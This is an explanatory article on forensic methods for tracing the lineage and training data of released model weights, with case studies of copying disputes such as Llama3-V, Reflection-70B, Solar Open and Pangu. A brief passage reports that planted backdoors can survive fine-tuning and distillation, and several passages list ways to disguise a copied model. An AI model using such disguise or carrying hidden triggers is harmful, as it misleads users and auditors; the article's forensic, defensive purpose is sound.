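# Forensic Methods for Tracing the Lineage and Training Data of Released Model Weights

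## Lineage, training data and what a released model leaves to examine

A neural network learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its weights. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the working model, train it further on other data, blend it with a second model, shrink it, and upload the result under a new name. Much of this sharing happens on the Hub, a public site run by the company Hugging Face that hosts millions of models. Uploaders may state which model they started from and what data went into the new one, but the Hub does not require or check this information. Model forensics consists of methods for trying to recover it from the weights, the model's outputs, or marks that a developer planted before release.

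A model's lineage is the chain of earlier checkpoints (saved copies of weights) that its weights came from. The checkpoint someone starts from is the base model, or parent, and the resulting model is a derivative. A released model whose origin is in doubt is the suspect model.

Tracing lineage has so far depended a good deal on volunteers. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool that checks ancestry from weights, recounts three disputes. In June 2024, the Llama3-V project turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. That September, outsiders compared weights and found that Reflection-70B did not match its marketing as a breakthrough fine-tune. In July 2025, an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat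 it.

### Inside a checkpoint

A checkpoint stores its weights in named arrays called tensors. In a language model, most of the weights belong to a stack of layers that share one design. Each layer has attention matrices, which let the model use earlier parts of a text while it processes the current word, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices, which transform each position separately. Normalization vectors, with only a few thousand numbers each, rescale the values passing through the layer. The tokenizer, which ships in separate files, holds the rules for splitting text into tokens, the word fragments that the model takes in and produces.

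A common file format, safetensors, opens with a header that lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. An examiner can learn the whole layout from these few kilobytes, then fetch only the slices of interest. Bin Adil and Aamir sample a model of 7 billion weights by reading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes.

Before training, a program fills the matrices with random numbers generated from a seed. This random state is called the initialization. Pretraining then adjusts the numbers using a very large body of text, typically by having the model repeatedly predict the next token. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose such as following instructions or answering medical questions.

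Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change what a network computes, so nothing pushes two training runs toward the same order. Independent models, which are trained from separate random initializations, therefore have very different weights when compared number by number, even if they share an architecture and data. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that a child model keeps most of its parent's neuron order. Most tests on weights use this difference between related and independent models.

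### Ways of making one model from another

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models on the Hub, had its annotators count a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and modifies them through further training, quantization or merging. Using the same architecture or code does not count.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. If W₀ is a matrix in the base model and W is the same matrix in the derivative, then W = W₀ + Δ, where Δ is the weight difference, also called the task vector. Continued pretraining is the same operation with far more data, so Δ tends to be larger and the two models' weights less similar.

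Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W₀ and learns only a correction, W = W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can alter about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000. The uploader can publish B and A alone, as a small file that is useless without the base model, or add their product to W₀ and publish what looks like an ordinary full model. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, note that the merged model still differs from its base by a matrix of rank at most r in each layer, and that two LoRA siblings of ranks r₁ and r₂ differ by rank at most r₁ + r₂. These low ranks are a trace of LoRA because the difference between two unrelated matrices would normally have full rank, in the thousands.

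Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. A typical recipe adds scaled task vectors to a shared base: W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀), where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each parent contributes. A family tree that allows only one parent per model therefore cannot represent a merge.

Two other operations, pruning and quantization, are mostly ways to reduce the memory and computation needed to run a model. Pruning deletes weights by setting individual ones to zero or by cutting out whole rows or layers. Quantization rounds each weight so it can be stored in fewer bits. A four-bit version of Mistral-7B, for example, takes up 4.4 gigabytes.

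People chain these steps. One upload on the Hub's trending list in late October 2026 was called DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017-abliterated-GGUF. The name suggests a base model, an edit to remove its refusals, and a conversion to GGUF, a format popular for quantized copies. But Cisco's published standard, the Model Provenance Constitution, does not accept naming conventions as sufficient evidence of descent.

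In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying any weights. Cisco counts this as a provenance link. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, apply the same standard but add that training on synthetic data from another model does not count unless it amounts to formal distillation. That distinction seems hard to apply in practice. Bin Adil and Aamir exclude distillation because weight forensics inherently cannot detect it. Their narrower usage is more convenient for an examiner because it does not treat the teacher as a parent, and evidence for a teacher has to come from behaviour rather than weights.

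Cisco also lists similarities that do not count as descent. OpenLLaMA has the architecture and tokenizer of Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch. The 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama 2 are separate models, as are T5 and mT5, despite their similar names. The list also includes two models trained from the same random seed. Neither descends from the other's trained weights, but some tests can detect their shared starting point.

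### The questions, and what each level of access allows

"Where did this model come from?" covers several different questions, and people in a dispute often answer one while believing they have answered another.

- Do these two models share an ancestor? A high similarity between their weights can settle this.
- Which of them is the parent? The same similarity score cannot settle this, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Two siblings may also resemble each other with neither descending from the other.
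- What data did someone fine-tune the derivative on?
- Was this particular text in the training data? This is membership inference. Dataset inference asks the same of a whole collection, pooling many weak signals.
- Did the developer train it on that other model's outputs?

Knowing a model's ancestry partly answers questions about its training data, because a model that descends from another inherits the effects of its ancestor's training data. However, shared training data does not imply shared ancestry, since two laboratories can train on the same public web text without sharing any weights.

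With full weights, an examiner can compare matrices directly on an ordinary laptop. They can also run the model and record its internal activations, which takes a graphics processor and more time. With token probabilities, the examiner can see the probability the model assigned to each possible next token and measure how well it predicts a given passage. Most membership tests rely on this measurement. Probabilities can also help trace lineage. The company VAIL, whose method Chang and colleagues use, feeds a model fixed input tokens, fits a linear approximation to the resulting scores, and compares the sizes of that approximation's eigenvalues, stored as a vector, with those of other models. With text alone, the examiner can only ask questions and read the answers. Researchers have built family trees of models from outputs, but each answer carries less information than the probabilities behind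 it.

All of this is possible with a model released on a hub. The alleged parent or teacher is often harder to examine, because it may be a commercial product that returns little more than text.

Whatever access the examiner has to a model, they look for a fingerprint, a measurable trait that the model's derivatives tend to keep. A fingerprint is intrinsic if it arises from ordinary training and planted if the developer added it on purpose. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer puts into weights or outputs to recognise them later.

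### Reading a score

Suppose an examiner tests a similarity score on pairs of models whose history is already known. Four pairs are parent and child, and they score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.60. Ten pairs are independent; one scores 0.70 and the other nine score below 0.60. The scores of the ten independent pairs form the background distribution.

If the examiner flags every pair scoring above 0.65, the test catches three of the four true pairs and wrongly flags one of the ten independent pairs, a false positive rate of 10%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random true pair scores higher than a random independent pair. The true pair scores higher in 39 of the 4 × 10 = 40 possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.975. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

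Suppose a suspect model scores 0.72 against its alleged parent. The p-value is the probability of a score at least that high if the two were unrelated. The usual estimate adds one to the number of background pairs that score at least 0.72 and divides by the total number of pairs plus one. None of the ten background pairs reaches 0.72, so the estimate is 1/11, or about 0.09. Ten pairs can't give a lower p-value, even for a score of 0.99. Chang and colleagues use the same formula with 100,000 random shuffles in place of the ten pairs, and one of their p-values, 0.00001, is the smallest their procedure can produce.

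The chance that two models are unrelated depends on the p-value, how plausible the accusation was beforehand, and how many other models the examiner tried first, so a p-value of 0.09 does not mean a 9% chance that they are unrelated. The number of models tried is a serious matter for anyone scanning a whole hub.

A raw similarity score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of unrelated models. The accusation against Huawei rested on a correlation of 0.927 between two models' layer-by-layer statistics. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over that number for days before someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated pairs. Results from small test sets also need careful interpretation. Bin Adil and Aamir's own tool reached an AUROC of 1.0, with no false positives, on 13 true pairs and 107 unrelated ones. This is a good result, but zero errors in 107 tries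 is still compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 3%, even if the tries are treated as independent.

### Why ancestry matters

Licensing is the most immediate reason to trace a model's lineage, because a derivative can carry obligations from its parent that a user cannot identify without knowing the parent. Even permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 require redistributors to keep the licence text and copyright notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Where a training dataset did have proper notices, only 27.59% of the models built on it kept them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traces families of models on the Hub, found that licences drift between generations from restrictive commercial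 terms toward permissive or copyleft ones, often in breach of the upstream licence.

Flaws can pass between models in the same way. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger in the input. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately planted backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and another in which a specially built one passed from teacher to student through distillation. These results show that a new name and further training are poor grounds for assuming that a model has no inherited flaws, although constructed cases do not show that every upstream defect persists.

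A model's publisher and its base weights can come from different countries, though officials and buyers often take the publisher's country as shorthand for the model's national origin. NVIDIA is an American company, but of 46 Nemotron models that Chang and colleagues examined, 27 have documented base weights from Alibaba's Qwen and nine from Meta's Llama. Most American open models above 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face report covered by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Regulators can reasonably use the publisher's country to decide legal jurisdiction, but they have to examine the weights to address inherited vulnerabilities.

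Copyright raises questions about training data more than about lineage. American courts decide fair use case by case, and Jewitt and colleagues point to two 2025 rulings that went different ways, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. One disputed question is whether training retains copies of protected work. To bring such a claim, a rights holder first needs some evidence that the work was in the training set, which may be that of an ancestor model several steps back.

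### The record on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 model repositories on the Hub in late October 2026. Each repository can include a model card, a text file with structured metadata at the top. One metadata field, base_model, gives the Hub name of the parent, or a list of names for a merge. The uploader fills it in, or in some cases the uploader's software does. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the site infers whether the relation is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, unless the uploader sets that by hand. The field is optional and nobody verifies it. The card is also optional, according to the company's *LLM Course documentation*.

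Bin Adil and Aamir report that over 60% of models have no documented parentage. The figure comes from Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, who analysed about 800,000 models in 2024. Some 36% had no card. The researchers used a language model to check the remaining cards and found nothing useful about ancestry in roughly 35% of them, which brings the total to about 60%. Many of the other cards named only the original foundation model at the root of the family and skipped the actual parent. From a manual check of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the parent, which would be at most about a fifth of all models.

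Documentation was little better in 2025, when the Hub held over 1.5 million models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of them specified a parent. Counts of model cards disagree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that 67% of models have a card, while Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues say in one passage that over 60% lack one and in another that over 50% do. These figures don't measure concealment, since a model trained from scratch has no parent to declare.

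Even when the base-model field is empty, the body of the model card may name the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) took 2,055 cases in which the base model was already on record, ignored the metadata, and extracted the model names mentioned in the body of the card. The first name was correct 54.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% for a trained method that used the Hub's network of links. The 54.2% figure probably overstates how well the approach works when the field is empty, because people who fill in the field are also more likely to write a decent card.

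Even when the field is filled in, it can be wrong. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) had to filter out models listed as their own parent. For merged models it kept only the most downloaded parent, which sensibly avoids double counting but also drops real ancestors. Bin Adil and Aamir did not use the field to build their test set, because a tool meant to audit the field can't be tested against it. They relied instead on the publishing organisations' technical reports and release notes, which gave them 15 models.

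## Stating the claim and checking files and documentation

An examination begins with a written claim specific enough to test, such as that model B's weights descend from model A's, rather than a vague accusation such as "they copied our model." The examiner names the exact files, since uploaders can replace files without changing a model's name. A model that processes images usually combines an image encoder with a language model, and the two can have different origins, so the examiner also states which part of the model the claim covers.

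Before looking at the evidence, the examiner should also write down the innocent explanations and the findings that would favour them. Training logs and early checkpoints from B's developer would count strongly against descent if they show that training started from random weights. A match between A's and B's layer sizes counts for very little if a dozen unrelated models have the same sizes. The most difficult alternative is a common ancestor. If A and B are both fine-tunes of Llama 3, their weights will be very similar even if B's developer took nothing from A, so the claim must be that B contains something A's developer added after starting from Llama 3.

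### Two definitions of a related pair

The answer also depends on what counts as descent. Under Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, two models are linked if one started training from the other's trained checkpoint, learned from it through formal distillation, came out of a mechanical change such as quantization or merging, or is a byte-for-byte copy. Any chain of these steps also counts, but training on another model's synthetic data does not. The standard accepts three kinds of evidence for a link:

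- official documentation in which the releasing organisation names the parent and the method;
- checkpoint verification, by matching hashes, comparing the models layer by layer, or running scripts that reproduce the derivation;
- third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited.

Cisco labels a pair of models independent if the evidence is ambiguous. It reasons that a false link leads directly to a licensing accusation or a security notice, while manual review, licence audits and forensic analysis can catch a missed one. Bin Adil and Aamir likewise call a false accusation the worst failure of a lineage tool. This default is sensible for public accusations, but an examiner who is already doing the forensic analysis can't rely much on it as a later check for missed links. It also means that Cisco's "independent" label covers both pairs with demonstrably separate histories and pairs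 that nobody could settle.

"Widely cited" is a weak requirement, since even the unrepeatable analysis of Huawei's Pangu model got international press coverage. It is also unclear what counts as checkpoint verification. Layer-by-layer comparison qualifies, but Chang and colleagues read the same standard as ruling out statistical similarity on its own. When a model has been fine-tuned, its layers no longer exactly match the original's, so comparing them mostly yields similarity scores.

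Statistical tests on weights usually define relatedness differently. Their null hypothesis is that the two models began from separate random initializations, and they measure how surprising the observed weights would be if that were true. This definition doesn't rely on model cards, and in some cases it gives different answers from Cisco's. A distilled student that starts from fresh random weights is linked to its teacher under Cisco's definition but independent under the statistical one. Two separate training runs from the same seed are unlinked under Cisco's definition, although they did not start independently. Two fine-tunes of one base are not independent either, but their status under Cisco's definition is less clear because each of its conditions describes a step from parent to child. Anyone reporting that two models are "related" should therefore state which definition they used.

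### File hashes and tensor headers

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's bytes. If two weight files have the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256, they are for practical purposes the same file. No other quick check gives such strong evidence, but a match does not show who had the file first.

A hash mismatch is very weak evidence that two models are unrelated. Changing one byte changes the hash, and so does saving the weights in another number format or splitting them across files differently. For example, Bin Adil and Aamir tested Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, which uses the 16-bit format bfloat16, while its parent, Llama 2 7B, uses float16. Their file hashes therefore cannot match, even though their weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means that they are proportional.

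Hashing each tensor separately finds some matches that a whole-file hash misses. Fine-tuning only certain layers leaves the others unchanged, and their tensors still match after someone renames them or repackages the files. The examiner should ignore trivial tensors, such as a vector of ones, because they match between unrelated models. A match applies only to the component that contains the matching tensor, since two image-reading models may share a public image encoder and nothing else.

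The tensor list in the safetensors header is the next thing to compare. Identical lists show that two models have the same design, but not that their weights have a common source. Bin Adil and Aamir deliberately keep the independently trained OpenLLaMA in their reference database to catch methods that confuse the two. Tensor names are even weaker evidence because they can be changed. *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes renaming parameters among the ways to disguise a stolen model.

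Different lists do not rule out descent either. SOLAR-10.7B's developers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool returned "no match" for the expanded model, although its parent is documented, because the tool compares models layer by layer and does not align models of different depths. The tool did report the mismatch in layer count, so the examiner can at least see why the comparison failed.

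### Configuration values and vocabularies

The configuration file, usually called config.json, records the number of layers, their width and other design choices. Models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral share many building blocks. Cisco notes that a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently.

Some configuration values are more informative than others. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an image-reading model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, as does any model built in the ordinary way on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. But its configuration also has settings for processing images that the text-only Llama 3 does not need, including 96 query vectors and a maximum of nine slices per picture. A match on these settings is better evidence of a connection with MiniCPM, though the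 connection may be limited to code. Configuration files sometimes also name the repository that supplies a model's custom code, and an uploader who rewrites the model card may forget to change that name.

Cisco's software is less strict about configurations than its standard, the Constitution, which says that architectural similarity is insufficient evidence. The open-source *Model Provenance Kit* compares configurations first (its launch was covered in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, April 2026). If the architectures match exactly, or the family and dimensions match, the tool returns the verdict "Confirmed Match" and leaves the weights out of the final score. A team that used an exact copy of a public configuration and trained from scratch would therefore get the same verdict as a team that copied the weights.

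In Cisco's benchmark, the tool correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2, so not every lookalike triggers this rule. It misclassified only four of 111 pairs. However, Cisco had also used a 111-pair benchmark to decide how much each weight signal should count. If it was the same benchmark, the result probably overstates the tool's accuracy. An examiner would do better to read the separate score based on weights alone, as Chang and colleagues did in their study of Nemotron and Qwen.

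The tokenizer's vocabulary is another quick comparison. Cisco's tool uses the Jaccard index,

J = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|,

which is the number of tokens that appear in both vocabularies divided by the number that appear in at least one. A high value often means only that two developers chose the same public tokenizer. StableLM and Pythia both use the one from GPT-NeoX, and they can score as similar despite having no shared weights. For this reason Cisco reports tokenizer scores but keeps them out of the verdict.

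The index can also obscure the most useful evidence. Suppose two developers start from the same public vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and one adds 20 of its own. The index is 128,000/128,020, or about 0.9998. If the other adds the same 20, the index rises only slightly, to 1, but the shared additions are much harder to explain by coincidence than tokens that anyone could download. It is better to list and compare the tokens that depart from the public vocabulary.

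Low vocabulary overlap does not rule out that a suspect model was derived from another. Developers sometimes rebuild a vocabulary for a specialist field and then continue training the old weights, and Cisco's tool got four pairs wrong, including pairs of this kind. The Constitution also lists swapping the tokenizer as a way to conceal a model's parent.

### Code, model cards and dates

Matching code proves at most that someone copied code, since a developer can use borrowed code to train entirely new weights. A developer can also write new code to load borrowed weights, so a lack of matching code does not rule out copied weights. Comments, odd variable names and spelling mistakes are useful evidence of copied code because two programmers are unlikely to produce the same ones separately. A licence header that names another company is direct evidence of where a file came from, but it may be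 there because the developer properly kept a required notice.

Model cards and release notes record what the publisher chose to declare. A publisher has little reason to falsely admit that its model started from a competitor's, so such an admission is good evidence. A claim that the model was "trained from scratch" benefits the publisher and needs checking against the weights. Failure to name a base model should not count as a false statement. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool flags an inconsistency only if the weights contradict an explicit claim, so an empty base-model field does not trigger a flag.

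None of these matches shows which model came first, but a repository's commit history, its dated log of changes, can help. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2_5* repository has a tokenizer file dated 19 May 2024, ten days before the announcement of Llama3-V, which MiniCPM's developers later alleged was copied from their model. The person making a commit can sometimes set its date, so download records and independent archives are more reliable where they exist.

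### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

On 29 May 2024, the developers of Llama3-V claimed they could train an image-reading model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V for only $500. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), social media users then found that Llama3-V's structure and code were very similar to those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, with some variables renamed. The two models also had the same tokenizer, including special symbols that MiniCPM's developers had newly defined. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* adds that they had the same configuration file.

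Only some of this evidence was strong. ModelBest had built MiniCPM on Llama 3, so any honest project that also started from Llama 3 would share many of MiniCPM's settings and most of its vocabulary. Such a project would also fail a test for independent initialization, at least in the language part of the model. The new special symbols were better evidence because Llama 3 does not have them, but anyone could have downloaded the tokenizer and trained other weights to use it.

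A test of the model's behaviour provided some of the missing evidence. MiniCPM's researchers had spent months scanning and annotating ancient characters on bamboo slips held by Tsinghua University, and had not published the data. According to TechNode, ModelBest confirmed on 2 June that Llama3-V could also read these characters and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Copying the code and tokenizer would not have given Llama3-V this ability. Training on MiniCPM's answers might have given it some of the ability, but Llama3-V's developers would have needed suitable pictures of the slips to get those answers.

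Two of the three developers, the Stanford undergraduates Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, had by then conceded that "our architecture is very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. They withdrew the model and apologised for failing to verify that the work was original, but their apology does not explain how the weights were produced. Sharma said he and Garg had asked the third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, for the training code and proof of originality but had received no response, Yicai Global reports. Training code and logs were probably the best evidence for clearing the project. The case for copying is still strong, but it rests much more on the unpublished data and the shared errors than on the matching configuration.

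### Reflection-70B

In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, founder of the startup OthersideAI, released Reflection 70B and promoted it as the best open-source model in the world. This time the developer had named a parent model, which VentureBeat's launch article, *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world*, identifies as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The article also says that the synthetic training data came from the startup Glaive. An official statement that names a parent and a method could meet the documentation requirement in Cisco's standard without anyone examining the weights.

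The dispute involved at least three claims: that the published weights were a new and unusually good fine-tune of that parent, that they had produced the advertised benchmark scores, and that the online demonstration service ran the same weights.

The scores were the easiest to check. The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that independent testers reran the benchmarks and got worse results, and that Shumer acknowledged the model had not reached the original figures. The reruns did not show which model it was derived from. The weight comparison that Bin Adil and Aamir recount addressed whether the model was the fine-tune Shumer had advertised. Subtracting one checkpoint from another can show how much a fine-tune changed and in which layers, but not how well the model does mathematics.

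Users also complained that the online service behaved differently from the weights they had downloaded. Some alleged that it ran another company's model, citing replies that identified it as an Anthropic model and signs that it used a different tokenizer. Such replies are poor evidence, because a model can learn to produce them from synthetic training data. A confirmed tokenizer mismatch would be much stronger evidence. A model's weights work properly only with the vocabulary used in training, so a service that splits text differently is very unlikely to be running the published checkpoint. The mismatch would not show whose model the service was running, since several models can use the same tokenizer.

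Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, later published a post-mortem. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*, he attributed much of the trouble to a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an external service and inflated scores on some tests, including the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K. He also released the training data and scripts. Anyone with enough computing power can use them to repeat the fine-tuning from the named parent and compare the result with the published weights. That comparison gives much better evidence about the declared lineage than the launch announcement does.

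## Comparing the weights of two models directly

When file hashes do not match, an examiner can compare the weights themselves. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its base model. Developers fine-tune with far fewer steps than in pretraining, and they keep the steps small because large ones would damage what the base model has already learned. The base model also predicts most of the new training text fairly well from the start, so its weights need little correction.

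INTELLECT-3 is a documented fine-tune of Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* counts how many numbers in the normalization vectors changed during that fine-tuning. More than 90% changed in the first three layers, but fewer than 10% changed from the fourteenth layer on, and only about 0.1% changed in some deep layers. The average change fell from about 0.0005 in the first layer to about 0.000001 near the end. Rounding may explain many of the unchanged values, because neighbouring numbers in the bfloat16 format differ by roughly half a percent and a much smaller change can be lost when the developer saves the file.

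### Cosine similarity and correlation

The most common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The examiner flattens two matching matrices into long lists of numbers, a and b, and computes

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²).

The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a change that is roughly perpendicular to the base matrix and ε times as long. The cosine between the base and the derivative is then 1/√(1 + ε²). A 10% change gives 0.995, and even a change as long as the original matrix gives 0.71. Independent matrices have a cosine close to 0, because their entries are spread around zero and the positive and negative products cancel. Two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of random numbers typically have a cosine about 0.0002 above or below zero.

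Trained models come fairly close to this ideal. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine similarity of 0.998 between a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B and its 16-bit parent, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. The gap is so wide that the exact threshold hardly matters.

Normalization vectors are different, because their entries are nearly all positive. Training usually starts them at 1, and the products have no negative terms to cancel the positive ones. Take two invented vectors:

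a = (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1)
b = (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1)

Knowing where a is high does not help predict where b is high. But the sum of their products is 4.00 and each vector's squared length is 4.04, so their cosine is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99.

Pearson correlation, also called centred cosine, removes this effect by subtracting each vector's own mean first:

r = cos(a − mean(a), b − mean(b)).

The centred vectors are (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Their products sum to zero, so r = 0.

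If two vectors have the same mean m and the same standard deviation s, the two measures are related by

cos = (m² + r·s²) / (m² + s²).

When s is a tenth of m, as in the example, the cosine rises only from 0.99 to 1 as r goes from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (a perfect match). Even when s is about 23% of m, unrelated vectors have a cosine of 0.95. Cosine works well for ordinary weight matrices because m is close to zero, so cosine and r nearly agree.

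### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

This property of normalization vectors led to a public accusation of copying. The South Korean government was supporting five teams to build national AI models and required them to train from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, chief executive of Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open 100B, the entry from the startup Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he pointed to a 96.8% similarity in some of the two models' normalization vectors. Sionic AI's later review gives the original figure as 0.99.

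The designs of the two models do overlap. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company stayed close to the proven configurations of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Solar is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Upstage followed the earlier models in choosing eight of 128 experts for each token and adding one that every token uses. But it left out the ordinary, single-MLP layers at the start of GLM-4.5 and built its own vocabulary of 196,608 tokens.

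At a public verification session in Seoul on 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, presented training logs and checkpoints. KoreaTechDesk reported that the loss (prediction error) in the logs started high and fell gradually, as it should in a model trained from random weights. A run that began from GLM's weights would normally start with a much lower loss, although a new tokenizer could raise it for a while. The early checkpoints are therefore better evidence than the logs. If Solar had started from GLM, its earliest checkpoints should be the most similar to GLM, and an outside examiner could test that.

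Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. Kim correctly noted that the disputed vectors make up about 0.0004% of the model. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 48 layers come to about 393,000 of Solar's 102.6 billion weights. He then argued that the remaining 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That does not follow, because the size of the part Ko compared is not evidence about the rest. KoreaTechDesk confused the point further by reporting that only 0.0004% of Solar's parameters matched GLM's.

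Ko apologised within days. He said he had gone public before cross-checking because the model was a matter of national interest. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* quotes him accepting that the similarity of these layer values alone can't establish whether two models share weights.

Sionic AI then published a revised analysis. The average cosine was 0.9497 between matching layers of Solar and GLM, and 0.9399 between layers at different depths, such as Solar's tenth and GLM's thirtieth. A cosine near 0.95 therefore doesn't show that a layer was copied, because layers at different depths score almost as high. After centring, the averages fell to 0.013 for matching layers and 0.011 for the others.

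The revision also added a pair known to be related and a model known to be independent, two comparisons that the accusation should have included from the start. The independent model was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, whose normalization vectors have the same length as Solar's and GLM's. For each pair, the table gives the layer with the highest cosine.

| Pair | Known relation | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
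|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | independent | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | independent | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | fine-tune | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |

An unrelated model scores a cosine of 0.99 on these vectors. The changes in the early layers show that INTELLECT-3's developers did not freeze the normalization vectors during fine-tuning. If they had, the vectors would match trivially and the last row would mean little.

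The near-zero correlation makes it very unlikely that the accused model is an ordinary fine-tune of GLM. Sionic AI concludes only that normalization vectors are not enough to decide descent. That seems right if the copying was deliberate, because retraining these small vectors or reordering the model's internal dimensions could destroy the correlation. The large attention and MLP matrices contain far more evidence, but the accusation did not use them.

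On 15 January the government advanced Upstage to the next round, although Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that evaluators criticised Upstage's lack of references to open-source models. The government rejected another entrant, Naver Cloud, for using the image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen without modifying the weights. According to the Korean site Newsspace (2026), an analysis released to developers found a cosine of 99.51% between the two encoders and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%, so centring barely changed the result. An untouched copy would score 100%, so Naver may have trained the encoder a little further, or the analyst may have compared it with a slightly different Qwen release. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and had used Qwen's only minimally.

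### Standard-deviation curves and the Pangu dispute

Comparing weights entry by entry requires matrices of the same shape, with their neurons in the same order. The group behind the accusation against Huawei in July 2025, which called itself HonestAGI, used a coarser measure that avoids both requirements. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, reduce each attention matrix to a single number, the standard deviation of its entries:

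σₗ = std(Wₗ), for layers l = 1, 2, …, L.

An attention layer has four such matrices (query, key, value and output), so each model gets four curves with one point per layer. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two models' matching curves, averaged over the four types. If the models differ in depth, the researchers stretch the shorter curves by linear interpolation. They also rescale every curve to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which makes the curves easier to plot together but does not change the correlation.

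The suspect model, Pangu Pro MoE, is a mixture of experts, whereas Qwen2.5-14B has a single MLP in each layer. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had used upcycling. In upcycling, a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, typically by copying its MLPs, and then continues training. The correlations between the two models were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, with an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

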